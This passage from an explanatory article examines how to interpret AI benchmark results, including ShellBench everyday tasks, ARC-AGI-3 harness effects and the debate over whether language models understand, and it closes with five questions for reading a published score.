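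The employee standard is strict. Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or revised all the models' results, but managers also send back many first drafts by people, and the models had no chance to revise. Epoch AI also dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping it makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it lowers the average score.

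### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking payments. The researchers grouped more than ten million real requests to AI assistants and based the tasks on the largest groups. A typical task gives the model a short request and 188 files to search, some of them out of date or contradictory. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 62.5% of the tasks on a single attempt.

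A task counts as complete only if the model meets every requirement, and there are usually seven or eight. Small error rates therefore compound, as they do over the steps of a long task. If a model had a 94% chance of meeting each of eight requirements and its errors were independent, it would complete only about 61% of such tasks.

In the restaurant task, an old listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email says it's closed for a private event. The model also has to consider everyone's budget, diet and travel time. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the user had asked them to name the files behind the decision, and they didn't. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 91% instead of 29%. The user might reasonably be annoyed about the missing file names, but the models clearly understood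 which restaurant would work.

*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that omissions of this kind caused 51% of all failures. Some other failures do look like poor common sense. One task requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered, which few parents would overlook, and 422 of 531 attempts failed that requirement. But an answer also fails if it doesn't mention the pickup, so Koc and colleagues caution that such requirements partly measure completeness. In a task about freight bills, 214 of 531 attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, but avoiding that mistake takes careful bookkeeping more than common sense.

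The score is little evidence of how models compare with people, since the study compares models only with one another. A busy person with 188 files to read might also forget to name a source. The score also doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests, because although the topics are common, developers added the complications, and each draft was reviewed partly for how difficult it was for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

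GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% on all three. Its average success rate per attempt was 62.5%, so if every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 24% on all three (0.625³). About two-thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it failed all three times, so most weren't occasional slips. Some of the inconsistency may come from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks and graded each attempt only once (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). When the researchers had it grade 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, it gave six of them both passing and failing grades.

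The results also allow a direct test of how well a general index predicts everyday work. The table compares four leading models. The index scores come from Mantell and Stewart, except the score for Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | ShellBench, average | ShellBench, highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
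| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 47.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 | 61.4% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have the same index score but are more than 15 points apart on everyday tasks. Some of that gap could be due to the judge, which comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, though Claude Fable 5.2 did well with the same judge. Expert exams can be an even worse guide. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 70.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, but Kimi completed only 35.4% of the tasks on ShellBench. The exam scores come from the companies' own launch tables and may reflect different tools, but that could hardly explain such a large reversal.

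### Skill, learning and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researcher François Chollet argued against inferring intelligence from skill, because developers can make a system reach almost any level of skill at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. A chess program that beats every human player may still be a slow learner if it needed millions of games to reach that level.

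Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes a related objection to exams such as HLE. In a remark that Riemer and Peter quote, he says that humanity's essence lies in "our ability to evolve and tackle previously unimaginable questions", which a static test can't capture.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation that Chollet co-founded, is meant to test learning directly. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by experimenting what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

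In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness (the software around the model), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long. The table shows the scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

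| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). At medium effort, changing the harness changed the score by almost 60 points, far more than any change in effort did. In the standard harness, the model probably had to rediscover much of what it had already learned, like a player who forgets the whole game between turns and has only a notepad.

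The two scores suit different comparisons. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which suits comparisons between companies. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. A widely shared comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score, so the title of Constantin's article understates the improvement.

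The choice of harness mattered much less on ShellBench, where the averages for five harnesses were all between 42.9% and 45.2%. It could still make a large difference for an individual model, as GPT-6.1 Sol completed 64.7% of the tasks with the Hermes harness and 53.2% with Claude Code. All five harnesses are full agent programs that people already use, which may be why their averages differed less than those of the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

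The ARC-AGI-3 result weakens the claim that models can't learn anything new. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so by that measure it learned the games faster than most of the people tested. But Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier experience, and the action count doesn't include the enormous amount of text and practice in the model's training. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and abstract games test only a small part of that ability.

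### The dispute over understanding

Well before the current generation of language models, researchers were divided over whether such models understand anything. In a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language technology, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited this split in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). They suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits, and that tests designed for people may not be suitable for determining which kind a model has.

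On that view, the absurd mistakes would be signs of an unfamiliar kind of understanding rather than a complete lack of it. This fits the uneven results well, but it would also fit almost any other mixture of successes and failures unless someone says in advance what a particular kind of understanding should enable a model to do.

Much of the dispute depends on whether understanding is a set of abilities or something that underlies them. If understanding car washes means drawing the right conclusions about them in many different situations, then understanding comes in degrees and tests can measure it. Li and colleagues' paired questions do this on a small scale, because a model has to notice both when a condition applies and when it doesn't. A correct definition would be weak evidence of understanding, since models can define a concept and then misapply it. One mistake would lower the estimate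 of understanding a little, particularly if the model answers correctly when prompted to think about the goal.

Riemer and Peter argue that human intelligence comes before language and grows out of having a body, needs and goals, whereas a language model has only language, with "nothing underneath". If understanding requires a body, needs and goals, a model can't have it however well it performs. But then a model that never made absurd mistakes like the car wash one would understand no more than a model that always did, so someone who holds this view can't consistently use such mistakes as evidence for it.

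In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any test of conversation within that limit, but only by looking up answers that its programmers had thought of. His example is a reason to consider how a system produces its answers as well as how it behaves. Present models can't work like Block's machine, because they have solved problems whose answers nobody had, but a high score on a public benchmark may still come partly from stored answers.

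Some observers think the best models already match or exceed most people at intellectual work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Given a single prompt, the model turned a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for programming the keyboard. It also used public agendas from 201 local governments to write a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it at the end of a semester.

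Mollick writes that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and now concerns taste and judgement. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 turned a famous 1941 poetry course by W. H. Auden into a website that was accurate but joyless, and it didn't identify the problem until he complained. This agrees with what Epoch AI found when it asked for a chart. But we can't tell from a few long projects how often simple errors occur, especially if the model checks its work along the way. Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 73.7% of the families in Humanity's First Exam under the strict rule, so simple errors are rarer but still occur.

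### How to read a score

Five questions help to work out what a published score means:

1. *Who took the test?* Look for the exact model, the date and the reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 29.8% of ShellBench's tasks at its lowest effort setting and 48.9% at its highest.
2. *How did the authors choose the questions?* If they kept questions that models had failed, or dropped tasks that models could do, a low score doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use.
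3. *How many attempts did the model get, and how many had to succeed?* For work that nobody will check, look for the share of tasks that the model gets right every time.
4. *Which harness did the testers use?* Compare two models only if both had the same tools and memory, or if each had the set-up in which people will actually use it.
5. *Which people provided the human baseline?* Find out how many there were, whether they were experts and whether they had the same time and materials as the model. If there is no human baseline, the score can't show that a task is easy for people or that the model does it worse than they would.
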